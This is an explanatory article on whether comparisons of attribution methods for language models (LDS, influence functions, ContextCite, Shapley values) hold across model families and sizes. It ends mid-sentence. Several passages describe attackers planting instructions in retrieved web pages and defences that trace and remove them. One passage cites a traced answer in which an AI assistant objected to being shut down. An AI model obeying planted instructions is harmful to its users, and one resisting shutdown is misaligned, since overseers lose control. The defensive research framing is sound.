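# Do comparisons of attribution methods for language models hold across model families and sizes?

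## What attribution methods do, and what it means for a ranking to hold

Attribution methods trace a language model's output back to the training data or prompt text that produced it. *Training-data attribution* scores training examples by how much each one changed the model's behaviour on a given output. *Context attribution*, which security researchers call context traceback, scores passages of a prompt by how much each contributed to a given output. Developers use these methods to find the cause of a wrong answer, clean training data and investigate attacks.

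Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that Google makes Excel, and nothing in the prompt mentions Excel. Some page in the training data may contain that mistake, and training-data attribution should rank that page near the top. In ordinary training data nobody knows which example was responsible, so researchers build cases where they do know. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) proposed training a model on invented facts until it memorises them. For *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for training-data attribution, Jiao, Pan and colleagues instead corrupted true facts, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google.

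The everyday case for context attribution is an assistant that searches the web before it answers. If an attacker hides a line in a retrieved page telling the model to give a certain wrong answer to a certain question, and the model does so, context attribution should point to the passage with that line. Text written without malice can also cause a wrong answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's search assistant suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its retrieved texts included a joke from Reddit.

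Both tasks concern causes. A page can agree with an answer without having helped produce it, so *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) separates *contributive* attribution (what led the model to the statement) from *corroborative* attribution (what supports the statement). *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes seconds to find word-for-word matches between a model's output and the 4.6 trillion tokens of text it was trained on, and warns users not to assume that the matching text caused the output.

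### Three questions that are easy to run together

Papers in this field tend to compare methods on one or two models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini in their main comparison. Readers then use the best-performing method on other models. Whether they should depends on which of three things they need to hold on the new model.

A *method ranking* is the order of attribution methods by a quality measure, on one model and one task. Somebody who uses a ranking to choose a method for a new model relies on the order staying the same on that model.

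A *source ranking* is the order in which a single attribution method places training examples or passages for one output. Whether the method orders them similarly on two models matters to anyone who computes attributions on a small model to explain a large one.

**Does a defence that works on one model work on another?** A typical defence removes the top-ranked passages and has the model answer again. It is evaluated by the *attack success rate*, which *AttnTrace* (2025) defines as the fraction of outputs under attack that match what the attacker wanted.

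The invented numbers below show how these can differ. X and Y are attribution methods, and p, q and r are passages of one prompt. The planted instruction is in p. Before any passage is removed, the attack succeeds 90% of the time on every model.

| Model | Quality of X | Quality of Y | X's order of the passages | Attack success after removing X's top passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | p, q, r | 5% |
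| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | p, r, q | 6% |
| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | p, q, r | 5% |
| D | 0.50 | 0.70 | p, q, r | 8% |
| E | 0.80 | 0.60 | p, q, r | 5% |
| F | 0.70 | 0.50 | p, q, r | 60% |

The method ranking and the defence both hold between A and B, but the source ranking changes. Between C and D, X ranks the passages in the same order but performs worse than Y on D. This can happen if D relies on r more than on q and X fails to detect it. The defence still works because it only needs X to rank p first. Between E and F, both rankings hold but the defence fails. Perhaps q contains a weaker copy of the instruction, which F follows once p is removed but E does not.

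A paper's report that a defence works on six models does not show that its method would beat rival methods on all six.

### How researchers measure quality

One way to judge an attribution method is to read the examples it ranks highest and see whether they look right. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a useful sanity check that is often subjective and unreliable. It proposes a stricter test, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which compares attribution scores with the results of retraining the model.

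It works as follows. Take an output z and draw m random subsets of the training data, each with a fixed share of the examples (half is common). Train a new model on each subset and record its loss on z, that is, how improbable the model finds z. Then add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. That sum is the method's forecast for the subset, and it takes no retraining. LDS is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the measured losses:

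$$\mathrm{LDS}(z)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}a_i(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here S_j is the j-th subset, f(z; θ(S_j)) is the loss on z of the model trained on S_j, a_i(z) is the attribution score of training example i, and ρ is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the values in each list. Researchers average the result over many outputs. A score of 1 means the forecasts put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means the forecast and actual orders are uncorrelated.

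Scores in practice are far below 1. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) reports a best score of about 0.21 on ImageNet, a standard image collection, and puts the low score down partly to randomness in training. Two models trained on the same subset with different random seeds (different starting weights or a different order of examples) end up with different losses, and no attribution method can predict that difference.

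This noise lowers measured scores more on some models than on others. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that if researchers average R seeds per subset, the correlation they measure is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to subsets. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation, and Spearman correlation shrinks in much the same way. The paper estimates λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model. With five seeds, the measured correlation is about 77% of the true one on the classifier and 98% on BERT, so a method that is equally good on both would score about a fifth lower on the classifier. For a given model and output, though, every method's correlation shrinks by the same factor, so the order of methods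 is safer to compare across models than the scores are.

LDS also can't measure whether a method detects that two examples matter only in combination, because it adds up individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a predictor whose direct forecasts correlated at 0.738 with retraining outcomes. When reduced to one score per group of training examples, the same predictor had an LDS of 0.386.

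For context attribution the equivalent experiments need no retraining, because researchers can simply delete passages from the prompt. The usual *removal test* deletes the k passages that a method ranks highest and measures how far the probability of the original response falls:

$$\text{drop}_k=\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C\setminus \text{top-}k,\,Q)$$

where R is the response, C the context and Q the query. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the drop is log 100, or about 4.6. The better method is the one with the larger drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also adapted LDS to prompts: they delete random sets of passages and check whether the summed scores of the remaining ones put the resulting probabilities in the right order. Removal tests exist for training data too, but there each method costs at least one retraining. Jiao and colleagues, for instance, deleted the 30 training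 examples that a method flagged as most toxic and trained again.

When researchers plant the sources themselves, they can count how many a method finds. *Precision at K* is the share of a method's top K sources that were planted, and *recall at K* is the share of all planted sources that appear in the top K. If a prompt contains six planted passages and a method's top five include four of them, precision is 4/5 and recall is 4/6. Recall cannot exceed 5/6 here, because the list has only five places. Recall was limited in the same way in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They inserted an instruction at five random places in long documents, cut the documents into passages of 100 words, and counted a passage as malicious if it overlapped with any part of an instruction. An instruction that straddles a cut produces two malicious passages, so there were often more malicious passages than places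 on the list. On one dataset, their method had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.77.

Planted sources give a clear right answer, but they test only whether a method finds a cause that somebody made conspicuous. They show little about how it would rank the many weak influences behind an ordinary sentence. They can also reward mere word matching, because a keyword search will find planted text that repeats the words of the output. Jiao and colleagues corrupted their facts to break this overlap.

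### What the measures cost

LDS requires by far the most computation of these. With M subsets and R seeds, it takes M × R training runs. Park and colleagues say it needs 100 to 500 models, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets with several seeds each. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, 8,000 times, using 400 subsets with 20 seeds each. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 65 times larger. Vary and colleagues' statistical corrections reproduce the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer runs, but reducing 500 runs fivefold still leaves 100. Jiao and colleagues consider LDS infeasible beyond the smaller language models.

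A removal test on a prompt needs only one more pass through the model for each method and output. Precision and recall need no extra model runs once the attributions exist, apart from one round of fine-tuning if the planted sources are training examples. The rest of the computation is the attribution itself, which takes much longer with some methods than others. On one dataset in *TracLLM*, scoring each passage alone took 4.2 seconds per output, and the paper's own method took 404 seconds.

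Some methods themselves need too much compute to run on large models. Jiao and colleagues left EK-FAC and DataInf out of their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model because neither scaled to it under their setup. Researchers therefore compare fewer methods on large models, using tests that need less compute. When the LDS ranking on a small model differs from the recall ranking on a large one, the change of measure alone may explain the difference.

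### Comparing two rankings

*Kendall's tau* expresses the agreement between two rankings as a number from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). It goes through every pair of methods and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite order and n methods:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose four methods rank W, X, Y, Z on one model and X, W, Y, Z on another. Of the six pairs, only W and X have changed order, so C is 5, D is 1, and tau is 4/6, or 0.67. But the top method has changed, and people usually want to know which method is best. If Y and Z had swapped instead, tau would also be 0.67, but the recommended method would be the same. A change at the top lowers tau less when the list is longer. With seven methods there are 21 pairs, and swapping the top two gives a tau of 0.90.

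Short rankings can also agree by chance. Four methods can finish in 24 different orders, and four of those orders give a tau of 0.67 or more against any fixed ranking, so two unrelated rankings would reach that level one time in six. A single tau from four methods on two models is therefore weak evidence, and stronger evidence requires more methods, tasks or models.

In the simplest version of tau, a tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement but stays in the denominator, so a ranking with ties scores below 1 even when compared with itself. A variant called tau-b corrects for this. Exact ties do occur. On one dataset of planted instructions, Wang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.94 both for their own method and for scoring each passage alone. On another, the figures were 0.96 and 0.95. They took 100 documents from each dataset, so a gap of 0.01 is about the weight of a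 single document, which is too little to rank one method above the other with confidence.

When methods differ by less than the noise, tau falls even if nothing real has changed between models. Suppose W is clearly the best method on both models and X, Y and Z are equally good. The three pairs that include W always agree. The other three are equally likely to agree or disagree, so they contribute zero on average. Expected tau is therefore 3/6, or 0.5, which looks like mediocre agreement even though the models do not differ and the advice to use W is sound. A table of averages doesn't show which differences could be noise, but resampling the test data many times shows how often each pair of methods keeps its order. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* does part of this by reporting 95% intervals from resampled subsets around its LDS values.

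### Family, size, target and proxy

A *model family* is a group of models that share an architecture and a training recipe, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2, and usually come in several sizes. *Size* means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Testing whether size alone changes a ranking requires models that differ only in size, and released models rarely do. Models from different families can also differ in training data, architecture, how they split text into tokens, and the fine-tuning that made them follow instructions. If a ranking of methods changes between Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are nearly equal in size, any of these other differences could be responsible.

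Comparing models from one family isolates the effect of size better. Wang and colleagues ran experiments on both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, which is about as close to a pure change of size as released models offer. Researchers can isolate size better still by training the models themselves, as Khaddaj and colleagues did with language models from 40 million to 760 million parameters on the same choice of datasets. But they also gave bigger models more text, following a standard rule for the best use of computing power, so their largest model had 19 times as many parameters as the smallest but took 370 times as much computation to train.

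Researchers often cannot run attribution on the model they want to study, the *target model*, because it is too large or its owner does not release the weights or the output probabilities. They usually compute the attribution on a smaller or more open *proxy model* instead. A proxy is useful only to the extent that its source rankings match how much each source affects the target's output. A stable method ranking does not guarantee this match, because one method could be the best available on both models and still pick out different passages on each.

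## How training-data methods compute their scores, and where the model enters

Most training-data attribution methods start from gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example is a list with one number per parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. A step taken for one example also changes the loss on other texts. For each text, its gradient and the example's gradient determine whether the loss rises or falls, and by how much.

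### Dot product and cosine

Write g_i for the gradient on training example i and g_z for the gradient on the output z to be explained. A training step on example i with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg_i, which changes the loss on z by about −η(g_z · g_i). The *gradient dot product* uses this product as the score:

$$a_i(z)=g_z\cdot g_i$$

A training example may have influenced the model early in training but have a gradient near zero by the end, because the model now predicts it well. *TracIn* (2020) therefore adds up the dot products over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), each multiplied by the learning rate at that checkpoint. The compute it needs grows with the number of checkpoints.

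*Gradient cosine similarity* divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so that only their directions count:

$$a_i(z)=\frac{g_z\cdot g_i}{\lVert g_z\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the test gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has the gradient (3, 0), and B has (1, 1.5). Their dot products with the test gradient are 3 and 2.5, which ranks A above B only because A's gradient is longer. Cosine similarity, which removes the effect of length, ranks B higher, with 0.98 against 0.71 for A.

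Gradient length depends on the model. Gradients are usually short for text the model already predicts well and long for text it predicts poorly. If two models predict different training examples poorly, the dot product can rank the examples differently on each model, even when the cosine similarities are the same. Using cosine similarity removes this source of disagreement, but it may rank an example first even if its gradient is so small that it barely changes the parameters.

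Both methods need a gradient for every training example. Jiao and colleagues estimate that computing gradients takes about three times as much computation as running the model forward. In one of their tests, each method selected 10% of a pool of a million texts for further training. Computing the gradients for the pool took about ten hours on eight GPUs, and training on the selected texts took an hour and a half.

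### The influence function

The dot product describes a single training step, while an influence function estimates the parameters training would have reached if an example had carried a different weight.

Suppose the parameters θ* minimise the average loss J over N training examples, and example i then gets a little extra weight, ε/N. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,g_i(\theta)=0$$

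Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives the rate at which the minimum moves:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}g_i$$

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing the example means setting ε to −1, so the parameters move by H⁻¹g_i/N. Multiplying by g_z gives the resulting change in the loss on z. The factor 1/N is the same for every example and can go:

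$$a_i(z)=g_z^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

A high score means that the loss on z would rise without example i. The inverse Hessian divides by curvature to account for how far one example can shift the parameters. That shift is small where curvature is high, because even a small move there makes the model worse on the rest of the training data, and it can be large where curvature is low.

Here are the scores of A and B again, with two different Hessians. Both are diagonal, so each parameter has its own curvature.

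| Score | A, gradient (3, 0) | B, gradient (1, 1.5) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.98 | B |
| Influence, curvature 4 and 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | B |
| Influence, curvature 1 and 4 | 3 | 1.375 | A |

Only the curvature differs between the last two rows. Because curvature depends on the whole training set, the influence function can rank two training examples differently for two models, even if both models have the same gradients on those examples and on the output.

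The derivation assumes that training reached a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks break this assumption. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that they have many minima and that training usually stops before reaching any of them, which leaves some directions with zero or negative curvature. Researchers therefore replace H with the *Gauss-Newton matrix* G and add a damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

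$$a_i(z)=g_z^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i,\qquad G=\frac1N\sum_k J_k^{\top}H_k^{\text{out}}J_k$$

J_k contains the derivatives of the model's outputs on example k with respect to the parameters, and H_k^out is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. G leaves out the curvature of the network and has no negative eigenvalues for the usual loss functions.

Damping can also change the order. With curvatures 4 and 1, B scores higher when λ is 0, but A scores higher once λ exceeds 8. At λ = 10, A scores 0.214 and B scores 0.208. Heavy damping outweighs the differences in curvature, so the order returns to that of the dot product. Whether a given λ counts as heavy depends on the model's curvature, so a value tuned on one model may be wrong for another. Jiao and colleagues searched for suitable values and chose 10⁻⁷ for one influence method and 10⁻⁵ for another.

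### Approximating the inverse

For a model with a billion parameters, G has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. But the formula only needs the product of the inverse with one vector, g_z. *LiSSA*, the algorithm that first brought influence functions to neural networks, finds this product by repeated correction:

$$v\leftarrow v-\alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)v-g_z\big]$$

Here α is the step size. Each step takes about as much compute as computing a gradient, and the method may need thousands of steps for every output. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J steps acts roughly like extra damping of 1/(αJ). With a step size of 0.01, stopping after 100 steps adds damping of about 1.

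EK-FAC simplifies the matrix instead. It ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs, so two small matrices can approximate the block. It then uses actual gradients to measure the curvature again along the directions those two matrices define. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights and a curvature block of about 280 trillion entries, but the two small matrices have 34 million entries in total.

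This saving allowed Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, to compute influences on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their calculation included only the parameters in the multilayer-perceptron layers, not those in attention. The curvature estimate has to be computed only once per model, but a full search still requires the gradient of every training example.

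DataInf takes another shortcut. It treats curvature as an average of terms g_k g_kᵀ, one for each training example, and swaps the order of averaging and inverting. A single such term plus damping has a simple inverse, so the score becomes a combination of dot products, computed layer by layer:

$$a_i(z)=\frac1\lambda\Big[g_z\cdot g_i-\frac1N\sum_k\frac{(g_z\cdot g_k)(g_k\cdot g_i)}{\lambda+\lVert g_k\rVert^2}\Big]$$

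The second term subtracts part of what g_z and g_i share with the rest of the training data. It cannot subtract much, because it removes a fraction of each direction in a layer and those fractions sum to at most 1. If the training gradients point in many different directions, the term removes little from each. With the same λ in every layer, DataInf should then rank examples much like the dot product does.

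According to *LoRIF* (2026), the original tests of DataInf concentrated on models fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA freezes a layer's weights and adds to them the product of two thin trainable matrices, together called an adapter. In a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 128 has one-sixteenth as many parameters. Attribution on adapter weights covers only the changes that the adapter can make. It also depends on how long the adapter has trained, because each matrix's gradient depends on the current value of the other. One matrix normally starts at zero, so the other's gradient is zero when training begins.

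### LESS, TRAK and random projection

*LoRIF* notes that storing the gradients is a separate problem. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a billion-parameter model takes 2 gigabytes, and a million of them take 2 petabytes. A *random projection* multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, and roughly preserves the dot products and cosines between gradients. With 8,192 numbers per example, a million examples take about 16 gigabytes.

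Shorter lists give larger errors. For two nearly unrelated gradients, the typical error in the cosine is about 1/√k for a list of k numbers, or 0.011 for 8,192. Examples whose cosines differ by less than that may swap ranks by chance. The error does not grow with model size, but it affects the ranking more on a model whose cosines lie closer together.

LESS combines cosine similarity with this projection and a correction for the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. The common optimiser Adam divides each entry of a gradient by a running measure of that entry's recent size. LESS compares g_z with the step that Adam would take on the training example:

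$$a_i(z)=\sum_t\eta_t\cos\big(g_z(\theta_t),\ \Gamma_i(\theta_t)\big)$$

where Γ_i is Adam's step and t runs over checkpoints. The running measures belong to a particular training run, and developers who release a model's weights usually don't release them. Users then have to fine-tune the model briefly to get new ones. Implementations also differ. Jiao and colleagues used one checkpoint where the original LESS used three, which cut the cost to a third, and they skipped the projection when selecting training data.

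TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues proposed, first replaces the trained model with a linear approximation and then computes influences in that, as Khaddaj and colleagues summarise it. In its simplest form, for a classifier, it takes the gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer rather than of the loss and projects it to a short vector φ. The score is:

$$a_i(z)=\varphi_z^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\varphi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

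Φ stacks the vectors of all training examples, and p_i is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for example i. The matrix ΦᵀΦ serves as the curvature and is small enough to invert exactly. The factor 1 − p_i reduces the scores of examples the model already gets right with confidence. TRAK then averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, so the compute it needs includes training those models. Because of this averaging, its scores describe a training recipe more than any one model.

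### Baselines that estimate no influence

BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, scores a training example by the words it shares with the output. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less, and long texts are penalized. BM25 doesn't use the model, so given the same output text and training data, it ranks the examples in the same order for every model.

*Representation similarity* runs both texts through the model and takes the cosine between their hidden states (the values the network computes internally) at the last layer and last token. It needs no gradients, so it takes about a third as much compute as a gradient method. The score draws on what the model has learned about similarity between texts, but it doesn't measure how training on one text changes the model's behaviour on another.

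| Method | What it takes from the model | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Nothing beyond the output text | Search constants |
| Representation similarity | Hidden states | Layer, how to combine tokens |
| Gradient dot product | Gradient directions and lengths | Checkpoint, which weights |
| TracIn | The same, at several points in training | Checkpoints |
| Gradient cosine | Gradient directions | Checkpoint, which weights |
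| EK-FAC influence | Gradients and curvature within layers | Damping, which layers |
| DataInf | Gradients and their overlap across the training set | Damping, which weights |
| LESS | Gradient directions and the optimiser's running measures | Checkpoints, projection size |
| TRAK | Gradients, their overlap and the model's confidence | Projection size, number of models |

### Early doubts about deep networks

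In 2020, influence functions looked unreliable on all but small networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the results of removing single examples and retraining. They began with a network small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. When they widened it from 8 units to 50, the rank correlation between scores and results fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also dropped considerably when they deepened the network to eight layers. On one small network, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it.

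On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper image network. But each of these figures comes from one test image and 40 training images, and the networks differ in more than depth. The effect of weight decay was also inconsistent. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was 0.42 when the network was trained with weight decay and 0.69 when it was trained without it.

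Retraining was itself a poor standard on the largest dataset. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more passes over the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. They acknowledge that a change like this can hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the experiments and the measures behind them, and attributes part of the fragility to the design of the evaluation.

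Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a different explanation. They split the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts. Most of it came from three differences between the experiment and the calculation:

- Retraining starts from new random parameters, while the influence function starts from the trained ones.
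- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining also adds the effect of training for longer.

The other two parts are errors in the calculation, one from treating a curved response as a straight line and the other from only approximating the inverse. In most networks they were at least ten times smaller.

What the damped formula does estimate, Bae and colleagues argue, is the *proximal Bregman response function*. Start from the trained parameters θ_s, take away example i, and look for parameters that minimise:

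$$\frac1N\sum_k D_k(\theta,\theta_s)-\frac1N\,\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

D_k measures how far the prediction on example k has moved from the trained model's prediction, and ℓ_i is the loss on example i. The model's loss on example i thus rises while its other predictions and its parameters stay nearly unchanged. This is still the usual account, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance in practice.

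The reinterpretation justifies the calculation, but the scores then describe only how one trained model would shift locally. The effect of deleting data and retraining is a different quantity, and so is the data's effect on a second model. Grosse and colleagues checked their 2023 estimates against the response function and left open how well that function captures the training effects people care about.

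### Better inverses and random training runs

Work from 2025 suggests that bad estimates of the inverse partly explain the poor results. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used EK-FAC to speed up the repeated correction in LiSSA, a combination they call ASTRA. ASTRA usually converged in under 200 steps. In many settings its linear datamodeling score (LDS) reached about 0.5, and averaging over several training runs often raised that to 0.6. On ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, ASTRA with this averaging scored 0.6, while EK-FAC scored 0.25.

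EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which may explain the size of that gap. A method's ranking can therefore depend on how well its approximations suit an architecture. Its settings matter too. Plain repeated correction worked best with step sizes of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1 on four tasks, and its LDS was very sensitive to step size. ASTRA used 0.01 on all four. Someone who reused one task's step size on another could easily conclude that influence functions had failed there. In some published comparisons, influence functions computed with LiSSA did worse than the plain dot product.

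Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also found that low-curvature directions contribute a lot to LDS. Early stopping and heavy damping suppress these directions the most.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested how the quality of the curvature estimate affects LDS as depth, width and training time change. They used small networks on 1,797 images of digits and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. The exact Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by a Gauss-Newton matrix that treats each layer separately, then EK-FAC, then a version of EK-FAC without the second measurement of curvature. This order held almost throughout, with one small exception after only 10 passes over the data, when EK-FAC slightly beat the layer-by-layer matrix.

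Greater depth lowered every method's LDS and widened the gaps between methods, mainly because curvature between layers grew. Width made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp drop found by Basu and colleagues, who, however, removed single examples, while Hong and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over 50 random seeds. Hong and colleagues warn that their ranking of methods may not hold for larger models, and they tested no transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

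*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian. It proposes sampling many parameter settings near the trained model and measuring how the losses on training examples vary with the losses on outputs. The paper reports results comparable to those of the best classical influence functions, and compute requirements that grow more slowly with model size.

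The randomness of training also limits LDS, and no estimate of the inverse can remove that randomness. Hong and colleagues cite work from 2025 that attributes much of the mismatch with single-example retraining to random starting points and random data order. The gains from averaging scores over training runs fit this account, because they imply that the scores from one run contain something peculiar to that run. Two copies of the same model trained with different seeds will therefore give somewhat different source rankings.

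### What the formulas predict

Raw scores should not carry over between models. Doubling the length of every gradient quadruples every dot product but leaves the ranking unchanged, so a rule such as "flag every example above 100" would need a new threshold for each model. Cosines always lie between −1 and 1, but their typical size can still vary between models.

If gradient lengths vary more from model to model than gradient directions do, source rankings by cosine should agree better across models than rankings by dot product. That agreement would not make cosine more accurate. BM25 ranks sources identically for every model given the same output text, so if two models depend on different sources, its ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

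The order of some pairs of methods should be easier to predict than that of others. DataInf should stay close to the dot product when training gradients are diverse, so noise will often determine which of the two ranks higher. If the result of Hong and colleagues holds for transformers, more exact influence methods should outperform EK-FAC by a wider margin in deeper models. Larger models in a family usually have more layers, so a comparison on the smallest may understate that margin. Changing the architecture should change method rankings more than changing the size, because it alters how well each method's approximation fits. Llama and Qwen models use similar transformer layers, so rankings are less likely to change between them than between a convolutional network and a transformer.

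The formulas are not enough to predict whether a small model will rank sources the same way as a large one. In theory, as networks of the same architecture become very wide, the dot products between their gradients approach fixed values that don't depend on width or random seed, so wide models should produce matching rankings. But the theory describes networks whose internal features hardly change during training, and large language models may be far from that.

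An early example suggests the opposite. Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down to the training texts that most influenced it. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the answer but had themes of survival and farewell. The example covers only one answer, and the search covered only part of the training data. The scores are also estimates, so some of the difference may arise because EK-FAC fits one model better than the other.

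A fair test of these predictions would require tuning damping, step size and checkpoints separately for each model. It would also require measuring how well the source rankings agree between two training runs of the *same* model, because a ranking that changes with the random seed will also change between model sizes, even if size has no effect.

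## How context methods compute their scores, and where the model enters

Removing a passage from a prompt needs no retraining, so many context methods remove passages and measure how the model's output changes. They differ mainly in which passages they remove together, and that choice can determine whether they find the passages that influenced the output.

Write v(S) for the probability of the original response R when the prompt contains the query Q and only the passages in the set S:

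$$v(S)=p(R\mid S,Q)$$

To compute it, a researcher runs the model on the shortened prompt followed by the response, and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to the response's tokens. The model generates no new text. Each such run counts as one *call* below. N is the set of all passages, and n is the number of passages.

### Leave-one-out, single-text contribution and Shapley values

*Leave-one-out* (LOO) removes each passage in turn and records how far the probability falls:

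$$a_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

It takes n + 1 calls, each about as long as the original prompt. *Single-text contribution* does the opposite and uses each passage as the entire context:

$$a_i=v(\{i\})$$

Single-text contribution takes n calls, but they are short. On documents of about 11,000 words, LOO took Wang and colleagues 192 seconds per output, compared with about 4 seconds for single-text contribution.

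*Shapley values* consider every order in which the passages could enter the prompt. A passage's score is the average rise in probability when it is added:

$$a_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S come before i. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ subsets, so researchers use a sample of orders. They shuffle the passages, add them one at a time to an empty context, record the change in v after each addition, and repeat with new shuffles. Each shuffle takes about n model calls.

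A few shuffles are often not enough. Suppose an attacker plants five copies of an instruction, and any one of them is enough to produce the output. In each shuffle, only the copy that comes first gets credit. With five shuffles, a given copy has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of scoring zero because it never comes first. With 20 shuffles, the chance is 1%. On one dataset with five planted copies, Wang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.68 with five shuffles and 0.95 with 20, close to what this simple calculation suggests. The extra shuffles raised the time per output from 456 to 1,876 seconds.

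What the model learned in training affects these scores too. Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the part of the probability that the context accounts for. If the model can already answer correctly without the context, v(∅) is high and there is little to divide among the passages. Single-text contribution does not subtract v(∅), so on such a model even irrelevant passages score high, and the ranking depends on small differences between scores.

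### Fitting a line to random removals

LIME, a general method for explaining classifiers, removes random sets of input features and fits a sparse linear model to the results. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed, applies the idea to prompts:

1. Draw m random subsets of the passages, keeping each passage with probability ½.
2. Compute v for each subset and convert it to log-odds, log(v/(1 − v)), because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1 and a straight line can.
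3. Find the weights w and the constant b that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\log\frac{v(S_j)}{1-v(S_j)}-b-\sum_{i\in S_j}w_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

The score of passage i is w_i. The last term pushes small weights to exactly zero, which suits responses that depend on only a few passages. In theory, the number of subsets needed grows in proportion to the number of passages the model relies on, but only logarithmically with the total number of passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 calls, and in one of their examples 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. A model that draws on more passages needs more calls, so the same number of calls can give good scores on one model and poor ones on another.

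Scores in log-odds can also differ widely between models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report scores for one question, about a musician who worked with King Crimson, on two sizes of Llama 3. Both models gave nearly the same answer, but the top sentence scored 1.82 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.96 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Taken literally, these scores mean that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by about 6 on the smaller model and 2,900 on the larger one.

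LIME gives more weight to subsets that are close to the full prompt, while ContextCite weights all subsets equally. The weights decide what the fit estimates. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) describes a set of weights that produces Shapley values, provided the scores must add up to the value of the full set. Equal weights without that condition produce the *Banzhaf value*, for which *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a short proof:

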